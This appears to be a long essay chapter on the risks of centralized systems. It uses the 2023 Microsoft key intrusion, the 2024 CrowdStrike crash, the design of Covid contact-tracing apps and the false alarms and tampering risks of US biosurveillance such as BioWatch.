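When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can therefore make a token for another user without knowing that user's password.

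In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group known as Storm-0558 began breaking into mailboxes hosted by Microsoft, using a key that the company had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of officials and private experts, explains that the key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail service's checks made it work for workplace accounts too. This let the group open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. It opened mailboxes at 22 organizations, including those of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

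Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It was replacing consumer keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them altogether that year to avoid another major outage, after the process had contributed to one. This left the old key in service for an intruder to use, and no automatic alert warned staff about its age.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert that used a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Once the department reported the problem, Microsoft could search its own records, identify 21 other victims and cancel the key for everyone. Most of those victims had no way to discover the intrusion themselves. The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge, which would let more customers detect intrusions.

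The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key but did not establish which was right, so it could not tell the customers who relied on it how it had lost control of their mailboxes. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon realized that the explanation was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024.

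### CrowdStrike, 2024: a faulty update

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls the rest of the computer. From there it can monitor other programs as they start, and it can stop malicious ones. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It tested new versions of the program and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files of detection rules to all customers at once, without giving them a choice. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to one of these files, which contained rules for detecting misuse of the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data.

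The template for the rules had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The automated tests also used wildcards there, and four earlier rules had worked on customers' machines. On July 19 CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in field 21. Its checking software passed the rule because it was also written for 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read memory outside the list and crashed Windows.

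Falcon had also been through Microsoft's certification tests. Those tests covered each new version of the program with the rule files available at the time, so they could not cover a rule CrowdStrike wrote afterward.

According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, so anyone who looked only at the number of machines would have badly underestimated how much depended on CrowdStrike.

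Withdrawing the file helped only machines that had not yet received it. The repair was simple, since someone only had to start the computer in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. But unless staff could automate this, they had to do it by hand on every machine, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours.

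CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors were online by July 24 and about 99 percent by July 29, the latter within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they somewhat overstate how quickly the crashed machines were repaired.

### Microsoft 365, 2026: an outage without an intruder

Microsoft's email, calendar and meeting services began to fail on November 12, 2026, and the disruption lasted about a day. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports problems in 74 countries and territories. It attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows, a surge of traffic when the Teams meeting service switched to its backup, and offline gateway equipment.

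One data center's failure can cause others to fail if they have too little spare capacity to take over its work. Suppose three data centers share the work equally and each runs at 70 percent of capacity. If one fails, the other two must each carry 105 percent, and they may fail as well. A provider can avoid this by leaving more capacity idle, which costs money, or by dropping less important traffic, which someone has to identify beforehand.

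An outage prevented British police forces from receiving crime reports online, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*, and pharmacists warned that prescriptions might be late. The outage also affected Australia's spy agency and federal police. Organizations like these need a way to reach their staff that doesn't depend on the provider that has failed.

Using a data center in another region may not protect an organization from an outage. In October 2025 a database failure in one of Amazon's American regions spread worldwide because services elsewhere depended on it. The outage lasted up to 15 hours and affected more than 1,000 companies. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes that year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and less to cyberattacks. An organization choosing a cloud provider should therefore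 plan for ordinary breakdowns as well as the rarer case in which someone takes control of the provider.

### What large providers do better

Few hospitals could defend an email server as well as Microsoft can, even after Microsoft's failures in 2023. Finding software flaws is what Varian calls a best-shot problem, where the result depends on the greatest single effort, and large companies can fund that effort. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* describes a Microsoft system of more than 100 specialized AI agents that helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows, four of them critical. Large companies would gain a further advantage if AI developers gave their best models for finding flaws only to selected organizations.

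A cloud company can also repair its service for all its customers at once, whereas Canadian government departments each had to fix their own servers after the Heartbleed bug.

The benefit of seeing so many attacks is harder to measure. Microsoft advertises that it uses 84 trillion signals a day to block threats, but customers can't tell from that figure how many attacks a smaller company would have missed. Microsoft's search for other victims in 2023 is better evidence, because it identified 21 organizations from a single customer's report.

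Relying on foreign cloud companies can also make a country's data safer from physical attack, as it did for Ukraine. Ukraine had required most government data to stay on servers inside the country. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed agencies to use commercial clouds, and the agencies copied important records to data centers abroad. Microsoft, which hosted some of the data, later said that an early Russian missile strike had hit a government data center.

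The protection came from distance, because cloud data centers can also be bombed. Belson's *閉鎖、停電、紛争* reports that in March 2026 drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The two Emirati facilities belonged to the same cloud region, so a customer who had kept a backup in that region could have lost access to both copies.

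### Staged updates and control over timing

Different safeguards would have helped in different incidents.

| Safeguard | SolarWinds, 2020 | Exchange Online, 2023 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | Little help, because the code stayed hidden for months | None | Most machines would have kept running |
| Customer control over timing | Only for customers who waited months | None | For any customer who waited 78 minutes |
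| Less privileged security software | None | None | Falcon might have failed without crashing Windows |
| A second supplier | For networks that did not use Orion | For mail held elsewhere | For machines that did not run Falcon |

In a staged update, the supplier sends a change to a few machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to larger groups, known as rings. CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules this way. Microsoft (2024) announced in November 2024 that security companies in its partner program must release all their updates gradually.

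Testing a new rule on a few machines first delays protection for the rest. Suppose a supplier with 8.5 million machines tries each new rule on 1 percent of them for an hour. A rule that crashes every machine would then crash 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. But if the rule blocks an attack that is infecting 1,000 unprotected machines an hour, the delay allows about 990 more infections. If a crash and an infection are equally harmful, a staged release is worthwhile as long as more than about one rule in 8,500 is faulty. If the attack is infecting a million machines an hour, more than one rule in nine would have to be faulty to justify the delay, so it would be better to release the rule immediately.

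A supplier that releases updates in stages needs a way to skip the stages in an emergency. An intruder who took control of the supplier would want to use it, so it should require approval from more than one person. The first group to receive an update must also resemble the rest, or a fault that affects only unusual hospital equipment will not show up in the first stage.

CrowdStrike now also lets customers decide when and where new detection rules take effect. A hospital could put its office computers in an early group and its emergency department in a later one. This requires staff who understand the choice. It also creates a free-rider problem, since every customer would rather let someone else test the update. If they all chose to go last, nobody would find a fault before it reached everyone. The supplier has to keep some volunteers in the early groups, perhaps by charging them less.

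### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft has also built a way for security products to work outside the kernel, in the less privileged part of Windows where ordinary applications run. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected security companies a private preview, and Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced general release on November 17, 2026. Sophos and Bitdefender each planned to put it in at least one product by the end of the year, and CrowdStrike planned to follow in early 2027.

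Security experts interviewed by CIO Dive before the release saw several drawbacks to running security software outside the kernel. The software would have the same privileges as malware, which would therefore have a better chance of switching it off. It would also run more slowly and might detect a malicious program only after the program had started. Microsoft says that its new system lets products block activity as well as observe it, which may partly address these concerns, but customers have little experience with it yet. CrowdStrike says the system will "augment" its kernel protection, so Falcon will presumably keep some of the access that made the 2024 crash possible.

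The change also makes other security companies more dependent on Microsoft. They would detect attacks through a system that Microsoft writes and maintains, while Microsoft sells a competing product. One faulty update to that system could affect all of them at once.

For machines that still crash, Microsoft has introduced Quick Machine Recovery, which can download a repair even when Windows won't start. It could have prevented much of the manual repair work in 2024. In the Pro and Enterprise editions, it is off until an administrator turns it on, so businesses that overlook the feature won't have it during an outage.

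### A second supplier and portable data

Installing two security products with kernel access on the same computer adds a second program that could crash it, so it is safer to run them on separate computers. If an emergency call center with 20 desks runs one product on 10 and a different product on the other 10, a faulty update from one supplier leaves 10 desks working. However, the center needs extra expertise to run both products, and it may miss an attack that looks suspicious only when someone sees all 20 desks together.

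Two suppliers may also rely on the same cloud. Amazon's 2025 cloud outage disrupted both Slack and Atlassian, whose products many offices use to coordinate work. If the buyer keeps a second copy of confidential data, it might copy only the records it needs in an emergency, to limit what a thief could take.

Data are portable if a customer can move them to another provider and use them there. Mukkamala mentions an AI company that sharply cut a startup's direct access to its models with less than five days' notice. Few hospitals could change their records system in that time. A copy in a common format helps only if the customer has software ready to open it and has practiced doing so. A daily copy can be up to a day old, which may be acceptable for staff lists but dangerous for prescriptions. Portability also doesn't protect mail that an intruder has already read.

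Outside Europe, regulators have moved more slowly than the vendors. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to manage their dependence on technology suppliers, and has let regulators supervise the most critical suppliers directly. The EU's Data Act, which took effect later that year, requires cloud companies to help customers switch to a competitor.

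In January 2025, the US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, so the country lost the panel that had obtained the facts about Exchange Online. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cloud companies have argued for official status as critical infrastructure. That status brings government help, often free, such as threat intelligence and incident response. It would not by itself require a cloud company to stage its updates, retire old keys or tell customers how an intruder got in.

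## Choosing where contact-tracing data are matched

In the spring of 2020, many governments wanted an app that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Human contact tracers already did this by interview, but interviews are slow, and a patient can't name the strangers who sat nearby on a train. Two groups of researchers, at first partners in one European project, designed apps that differed mainly in where the system worked out which users a patient had met. One group's design did this on a central server, and the other's did it on users' phones. Since both designs had the same purpose and used the same phones, comparing them shows unusually clearly what changes when one function moves out of the center.

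### One train journey through both systems

Suppose two strangers, Ana and Ben, sit near each other on a train for half an hour, and Ana tests positive three days later. In both designs, their phones use Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to broadcast random-looking identifiers. Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification v1.2* has phones change their identifiers about every 15 minutes so that nobody can follow a phone by its broadcasts. Each phone stores the identifiers it receives, so after the journey Ana's and Ben's phones each hold two or three of the other's identifiers.

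**Matching on the server.** France built its app on ROBERT, a protocol from two research institutes, Inria in France and Fraunhofer AISEC in Germany. When Ben installs the app, the server gives him a permanent pseudonym. It also generates his temporary identifiers, using a secret key that can turn each one back into the pseudonym. When Ana tests positive, a health worker gives her a code that lets her phone upload the identifiers it *received* while she was contagious. The server traces some of them to Ben's pseudonym and calculates his risk. Ben's phone regularly asks the server whether he is at risk, and the server answers without giving the cause.

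Britain's first NHS contact-tracing app, which the government tested on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, also matched contacts on a server. It relied on users to report their own symptoms. Ian Levy, one of the GCHQ directors who had proposed adding silent police participants to chats, defended the design partly by arguing that a server could look for suspicious patterns in those reports.

**Matching on the phones.** The main alternative was DP-3T, which Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, set out in three versions. In the simplest, Ana's phone picks a random secret, called a seed, and replaces it every day by the rule

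SK(t) = H(SK(t − 1)),

where SK(t) is the seed for day t and H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone derives each day's identifiers from that day's seed. With a new one every 15 minutes, that makes 96. After her positive test, Ana uploads the seed for the first day she was contagious, and the server publishes it. Ben's phone downloads it, recalculates the identifiers that Ana's phone *sent*, finds some of them in its own records and warns him. Nobody can work backward to the days before Ana was contagious, and her phone starts again with a fresh seed.

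Google and Apple built a similar system into Android and iOS, except that each phone generates a new key every day, unrelated to its earlier ones. Germany used it, as did the second NHS app, which launched in England and Wales in September 2020. Phones download little data to get the published keys. In the simplest version of DP-3T, each new patient adds 34 bytes, so 50,000 new patients a day would add 1.7 megabytes to each phone's daily download.

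Both designs still rely on central health authorities, which set the level of exposure that triggers a warning and usually confirm each positive test. The digital-rights group EFF points out that without this confirmation, trolls could flood the system with false reports. DP-3T moves only the decision about who was exposed, and the data needed to make it, to the phones.

### What each party can learn

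| Who is looking | Matching on the server | Matching on the phones |
|---|---|---|
| Server operator | Which pseudonyms were exposed, and possibly who met whom | The keys of people who report a positive test |
| Intruder who steals the server's secret key | Which recorded broadcasts came from the same phone, for every user | No such key exists |
| Eavesdropper with a Bluetooth receiver | Very little without the server's key | Whether someone he recorded later reported a positive test |
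| Someone who seizes a phone | Identifiers it will broadcast in the next day or so | Identifiers it broadcast over about two weeks |

Vaudenay (2020), in *Centralized or Decentralized?*, calls the server's secret key a single point of failure. If a government placed Bluetooth receivers in 500 railway stations, it could use the key to track every user from station to station, whether or not they were ill. ROBERT forbids the operator from storing names or phone numbers with the pseudonyms, but a corrupt operator could link the two when people register. If the key were changed regularly, a thief could use a stolen key only on broadcasts from one period. Vaudenay thought stealing the key would be disastrous but very hard.

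The two sides also argued about whether the server could reconstruct who had met whom. In ROBERT, Ana's phone is supposed to send each identifier separately through an anonymous channel, so that the operator can't tell that they came from one patient. Troncoso and colleagues consider this protection ineffective. Vaudenay agrees that a powerful operator could defeat it by analyzing network traffic. But he replies that the operator would learn only the contacts of people who reported a positive test, and that critics exaggerated when they said the system would expose everyone's contacts.

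Vaudenay worked at the same Swiss university as DP-3T's leader, and he was equally critical of the decentralized designs. His attacks work because anyone can download the patients' keys. A hotel could put a Bluetooth receiver at its front desk, store each guest's identifier beside the guest's name, and check the published keys every day to see who had tested positive. A shop could do the same when customers present a loyalty card, and sell the results to an insurer. A photographer with a good antenna could target a celebrity, and a group of volunteers could pool what their phones had recorded. Researchers had already built a prototype that matched identifiers to surveillance video. Because the equipment only receives signals, the victims would have no way to notice it.

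A published key also links all of a patient's identifiers for the day. Suppose an observer records 100 people near a station at ten o'clock and 100 at two, and only three people are in both groups. If the key matches an identifier from each group, the patient is one of those three.

Troncoso and colleagues accept that someone with technical skill can identify some patients this way, but add that doing so would probably break data-protection law. An attacker can also identify patients in a centralized system by registering many accounts, using each one to meet a single person, and waiting to see which account receives a warning. But the operator can limit registrations and look for suspicious ones, whereas nobody can audit a hotel's private copy of the public keys.

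Vaudenay wrote that centralized systems put every user's anonymity at risk, especially from the authorities, while decentralized systems put patients' anonymity at risk from anyone. He thought the choice was subjective. People who fear their employer or neighbors more than their government could reasonably prefer a centralized system. But the difference in scale matters a great deal to a designer worried about misuse by the state, because the hotel learns which of its own guests fall ill, while the holder of ROBERT's key could track every user.

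DP-3T's designers proposed two ways to make eavesdropping harder. The first is to publish a compressed filter instead of seeds, which a phone can check for identifiers it has received. Patients can then leave out periods such as Friday night, but the downloads are larger. The second uses the k-of-n idea described earlier, splitting each identifier into pieces so that a phone must receive enough of them to reconstruct it. The designers calculated that a phone within 5 meters would succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time within five minutes, and an ordinary receiver 16 meters away less than 1 percent. A better antenna would improve the eavesdropper's chances, and the method would probably require changes to phones' Bluetooth chips. The Google and Apple system used neither method.

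Inria's own researchers moved partway toward a decentralized design. In *Leveraging the best of centralized and decentralized systems*, Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues (2020) proposed DESIRE. When two phones meet, they combine their broadcasts into a secret token for that encounter. The server still calculates the risk, but it no longer creates the identifiers, so it has no key for tracking people. Vaudenay also mentions cryptographic methods for comparing two lists without revealing either, which are useful well beyond epidemics.

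### Who can cause false alarms

A false warning can keep a healthy person at home for days, and enough of them would make people ignore the app. In *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022) used software that either proves a protocol secure or finds an attack on it. They found 27 kinds of attack across ROBERT, DP-3T and Germany's app, and concluded that ROBERT was more vulnerable to mass false alarms. This is evidence against the earlier argument by the designers of *ROBERT* that full decentralization faced "important challenges" in resisting malicious users. One of the four researchers behind the 2022 study had helped design DP-3T, but others can check the study's models and proofs.

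The difference comes from what patients upload. Suppose 20 pranksters want to cause as many false alarms as possible. One is a cashier who has been near 300 people. The other 19 have each been near 50 different people, and one of those 19 tests positive.

- In ROBERT, the infected prankster can upload identifiers that all the others' phones received, so up to 1,250 people get a warning.
- In Germany's app, patients upload their own keys, but the infected prankster could upload the cashier's instead and warn 300.
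- Under DP-3T's strictest procedure, phones commit to their keys before the test, so only the 50 people the patient really met get a warning. Morio and colleagues knew of no country that had adopted it.

An attacker on ROBERT also needs only to listen, since a recorded identifier is enough to incriminate its owner. Against the other two systems, he has to transmit near his victims, which is harder to do at a distance and easier to detect. Morio and colleagues set up their own copy of the French server from its published code, and it accepted more than a million identifiers. They could not be sure that France ran the same code with the same settings, and a real operator might notice such a large upload. ROBERT did better against attacks that reuse identifiers after a delay, because it rejects any that arrive more than a few seconds late, while phones using Germany's app tolerated delays of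 up to two hours.

### How well the apps worked

The best-known evidence concerns the second NHS app. In its first three months, about 16.5 million people, or 28 percent of the population of England and Wales, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021, in *Nature*). About 6 percent of the people who received a warning later tested positive, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*.

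*Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021) estimates the number of cases averted in two ways and gives both estimates alongside the 1.9 million cases recorded in the same period.

| Method | Cases averted | Range | Reduction in total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model based on the number of warnings sent | 284,000 | 108,000–450,000 | 13% |
| Comparison of areas with high and low use | 594,000 | 317,000–914,000 | 24% |

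The higher figure made the news; Computer Weekly's *NHS Covid-19 app alerts 1.7 million contacts*, for instance, gave it as 600,000. It is also more doubtful, because people in areas with more app users may be more careful in other ways. The researchers reduced this problem, but couldn't remove it, by comparing neighboring areas with similar characteristics. The lower figure depends on assumptions about how far people obeyed the warnings. Six percent of 1.7 million is about 100,000 people, so each of them would have had to prevent nearly three cases on average, including cases further down the chain of infection.

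A change in the app's warnings makes it more plausible that the app had some effect. On October 29, 2020, a new version lowered the risk threshold and sent 2.9 times as many warnings per patient, and the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. England began a national lockdown a week later, which complicates the comparison, but a lockdown alone would not obviously have given areas with more users a greater benefit.

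Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) extended the modeling to a full year in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. They estimated that about 7 million warnings averted a million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). They also put the number of active users at about 13.5 million after a fault in the usage data was repaired in December 2020, noticeably fewer than in the earlier study.

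Much less is known about France's centralized app. It launched on June 2, 2020, and three weeks later the digital minister, Cédric O, reported 1.9 million downloads and just 14 warnings. Morio and colleagues give a later total of over 12.3 million downloads. Download counts don't measure how many people used the contact tracing, and there seems to be no estimate of cases averted comparable to the British ones.

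If Ana's and Ben's phones record the same encounter, matching on phones or on a server can produce the same warning, so the difference in results doesn't show that phones match contacts better. The results differ because of factors outside the matching, starting with how many people take part. At the peak in June 2021, about 24 percent of people in England and Wales had contact tracing switched on. If they were spread evenly, both phones would have been ready in about 6 percent of chance encounters. Doubling participation would have quadrupled that share. Roughly half of the users who tested positive then agreed to warn their contacts, which halved the share of encounters that could lead to a warning.

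Countries also differed in how fast they returned test results and what they told people to do after a warning. France launched its app as its first wave was ending, while Britain launched its second app as a new wave was rising. The October update changed the second app's estimated effect more than twofold without changing its architecture. Britain's centralized app doesn't provide a cleaner comparison. Kendall and colleagues report that nobody could separate its effect on the Isle of Wight from that of the testing and human tracing introduced with it.

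Decentralization made the results harder to measure. Kendall says the app's privacy protections left the researchers with very little data. A central server could have recorded which warnings preceded an infection, and health officials could have used that to set the threshold. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, likewise had to combine counts from Canada's server with a range of plausible assumptions. Part of this measurement problem can be fixed without a list of contacts, since the second NHS app sent anonymous daily totals and its operators adjusted the threshold.

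### When authorities reused the data

Singapore's TraceTogether matched contacts centrally, and its server could link identifiers to users' phone numbers. Ministers had said that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80 percent of residents had the app or a wearable token, a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and the government then disclosed that they had already done so in a murder case. The next month Parliament limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

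Under DP-3T, the police could not have used the log on a suspect's phone to list the people he had been near, because no server could link the identifiers to people. They might still have confirmed a particular meeting. Vaudenay imagines a burglary in which a Bluetooth sensor records the burglar's identifier. For the next two weeks, investigators who could read a suspect's phone could check whether it had sent that identifier. A centralized app erases its identifiers after use, so it leaves less of this evidence on the phone. A secure operating system can block such searches unless the police can get around it.

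Germany's Luca app let guests log visits to restaurants and other venues by scanning a code. A central server stored the visits in encrypted form, and reading them required keys from both the venue and the local health office. After a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, police looking for witnesses got the health office to request the guest data as though there had been an infection. They obtained the details of 21 people, although German law forbade this use. Splitting the keys did not protect the data because the restaurant and the health office both cooperated. Germany's official app also let people check in to venues, but it stored the visits on their phones, which compared them with published warnings. With that design, neither the restaurant nor the health office would have had a guest list to hand over.

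China's health codes combined central decisions with central command. PathCheck's *The Architecture of Trust in Contact Tracing* explains that only people with a green code could move freely and that security forces checked codes on people's phones. In June 2022, depositors who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Their codes turned red, even if they had not traveled there. The city's disciplinary authorities later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes and punished five officials.

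In a decentralized system, the officials could not have selected the depositors from a database and changed their status. Morio and colleagues found that even someone who controls the DP-3T server needs Bluetooth contact with a phone to trigger a false warning on it. Officials would have had to place a transmitter near each depositor or report one of the depositor's real contacts as infected. The larger obstacle is that only the phone's owner sees the warning, and the owner can ignore it. If a government required people to show the app's result before boarding a train, matching on the phones would no longer protect their freedom to travel, though singling out a group of protesters would still take more work than in a centralized system.

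### How Google and Apple set the terms

Apple's software restricts what an app can do with Bluetooth while it runs in the background. Governments that used Apple and Google's system could avoid the restriction, but they had to match contacts on the phones. France asked Apple to relax the rule for its centralized app, and Apple refused. Britain built its first app without the companies' system and found in tests that it detected 75 percent of nearby Android phones but only 4 percent of iPhones. It abandoned the app in June 2020. Apple's rules put centralized apps at a disadvantage unrelated to their use of servers, which is another reason that national results can't settle which architecture works better.

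The companies also decided what governments could add later. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the second NHS app that would have let people who tested positive upload the list of venues they had visited, because their terms prohibited apps that used the system from collecting location data. Britain had to release the app without that feature.

These terms prevented some of the misuse that occurred elsewhere, but no legislature had voted on them, and the companies could change them. Users also had to trust the companies' software. Vaudenay points out that an app has to pass its identifiers to the operating system to broadcast them, so it can't protect them if the operating system is malicious. Reading the app's public source code would not reveal this. An auditor would also need to inspect the contact-tracing code inside Android and iOS and check that it matched what the companies had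 installed on phones.

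## Running nationwide surveillance for disease outbreaks

Biosurveillance is meant to discover outbreaks, often from a few unusual cases or a trace of a germ in a sample, whereas a contact-tracing app can warn people only after somebody has tested positive. False results could lead officials to close an airport or send enough antibiotics for a city to the wrong place, so designers have to consider who could alter the results before they reach officials.

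### From a sample to a decision

The oldest method is clinical reporting. A doctor diagnoses a disease, the doctor or laboratory reports it, and the health department counts the cases. This works only if sick people seek care and somebody orders the right test.

**Wastewater testing** also covers people who never see a doctor, because many infected people shed germs into the sewers. Staff at a treatment plant take a sample and send it to a laboratory, which usually runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test. The test copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, so it finds only the germs that the laboratory has decided to look for.

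**Air sampling** draws air through a filter, which a laboratory then tests for germs that an attacker might have released.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, whether from a patient or a sewer. It may therefore reveal a new or engineered germ that no existing PCR test would find, but it also reads any human DNA in the sample.

Whatever the method, analysts compare the result with what is normal for that place, send an alert if it looks dangerous, and leave officials to decide what to do. In the US wastewater program, the slowest step is reporting the results. Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*, report that laboratories typically tested a sample within two or three days, and the result took another four days to reach the central database.

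### The main programs in 2026

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, runs that program. In 2024 it covered 1,871 sites and about 45 percent of the population. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reports about 1,300 sites for June 2026. The counts may not be strictly comparable, since the 2024 count includes sites that reported at any time in the year, but the program seems to have shrunk.

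Its funding has also been uncertain. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported in February that Congress had apparently averted a crisis. But the National Environmental Health Association warned that CDC would have no money for the program after September 30, the end of the 2026 budget year.

Britain has a smaller wastewater network, with 31 sites tested for 12 priority germs, but is investing heavily in metagenomics. According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), eight large hospital sites send data to a central platform called mSCAPE. The platform received about 900 samples between October 2025 and March 2026 and detected a suspected cause of disease in more than 90 percent of them. The government also plans to sample the air in crowded places. Fourteen departments and agencies use the government's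 Biothreats Radar, which combines official data with public sources to show biological incidents as they develop.

The main US air-sampling program, BioWatch, still operates in more than 30 metropolitan areas, according to the Department of Homeland Security's notice *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, which offered up to $10 million for field work from May through July. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that the office that ran BioWatch no longer exists and that the department has dispersed the office's functions.

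### BioWatch's 149 false alarms

DHS set up BioWatch in 2003, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Staff collect a filter from each air sampler, normally once a day, and take it to a state or local public health laboratory. The laboratory runs one PCR test for each germ on a short list. If a test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other parts of that germ's DNA, and declares an alert if those are positive too. The alert comes 12 to 36 hours after the sampler captures the germ. A local committee then decides, with DHS, whether the public is in danger.

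*Biosurveillance* (2015), by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, reports 149 BioWatch alerts from 2003 through 2014. Investigators linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a potentially fatal disease. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common those relatives were.

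DHS officials had denied that these alerts were false positives, because the system had detected something real. But that did not much help anyone deciding whether to evacuate. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that an alert in Washington in 2005 led officials to consider closing the National Mall. Health authorities there and elsewhere disregarded such alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

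The tests were quite accurate by ordinary standards. If 600 samplers, roughly the number in 2015, had run every day for 12 years, 149 false alerts would be about one for every 18,000 filters. But attacks are so rare that most alerts would still be false. With one real attack in a century, the same error rate would produce more than 1,200 false alerts for each true one. Officials who ignored every alert would nearly always be right, and a patient attacker could exploit this.

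The confirmation step was also less independent than it looked, because until late 2011 both rounds used tests developed by CDC. DHS then adopted Defense Department tests for the first round that looked for different parts of the germs' DNA. In December 2012 it added tests designed to distinguish the tularemia bacterium from its relatives, and there were no more alerts through 2014. GAO considered this consistent with a real improvement, but noted that the number of alerts per year had varied widely before without explanation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that no fix would be permanent because new strains and relatives keep evolving.

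A system that raises no false alarms may also miss a real attack. DHS said that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that DHS had never set the performance requirements needed to support that claim. Nobody can release anthrax in a city as a test, so DHS had relied on substitutes for the pathogen, laboratory chambers and computer models. GAO recommended that DHS buy no upgrades until it had established what the existing system could do.

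By then, DHS had canceled a plan for samplers that would run their own tests every four to six hours and send the results over a network. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the plan would have cost an estimated $3.1 billion over the first five years. At the old error rate, six to eight tests a day would have raised false alerts from about 12 a year to between 75 and 100. DHS officials also warned that hackers could plant false results or shut the samplers down.

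### What a captured system could do

BioWatch's errors show how officials respond to accidental false results. The table below lists inferences from how such systems work, not known attacks.

| Stage | What someone who captured it could do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Dilute a sample to hide an outbreak, or contaminate it to fake one | A second sample from the same place |
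| Laboratory | Falsify results for every site it serves | Retesting by another laboratory |
| Central analysis | Raise the alarm threshold for the whole country | Local health departments checking their own results |
| Alert | Withhold a warning or send a false one | Direct contact between laboratories and local officials |
| Decision | Send medicines to the wrong city, or close a district for political reasons | Hospitals whose patients don't match the official account |

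Some ordinary quality checks would also catch tampering. In 2023 and 2024, laboratories measured pepper mild mottle virus in about 65 percent of US wastewater samples. This plant virus is common in human waste because people eat peppers. If someone diluted a sample, levels of the pepper virus would fall along with those of the pathogen, and the laboratory might notice. About 30 percent of samples had no such control.

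CDC's central database is a more attractive target than any one treatment plant. Each new upload replaces the previous one, which makes it easy to correct mistakes but could also let an intruder with a health department's account rewrite that department's past results. CDC keeps an archive of submissions, so someone could discover the change by comparing the archive with the current data. A public log of cryptographic fingerprints of each submission, like the logs used for website certificates, would let each department check that nobody had altered its figures.

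Hiding an outbreak would work only until hospitals noticed the patients, but even a short delay could be harmful. If cases double every five days, a two-week delay lets them grow sevenfold. Faking an outbreak could do harm faster, by making healthy people take drugs with side effects and using up medicines needed elsewhere. More subtly, an attacker might leave a real outbreak visible but falsely report that the germ resists the usual antibiotic, so that doctors prescribe a worse one.

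A government could also suppress results from its own system. CDC staff review the wastewater data before publishing them each week. This is a sensible precaution, but it would give a dishonest administration the chance to withhold the data. Health departments manage about 80 percent of the sites, however, and those that keep their own results could publish them independently.

### One national laboratory or several

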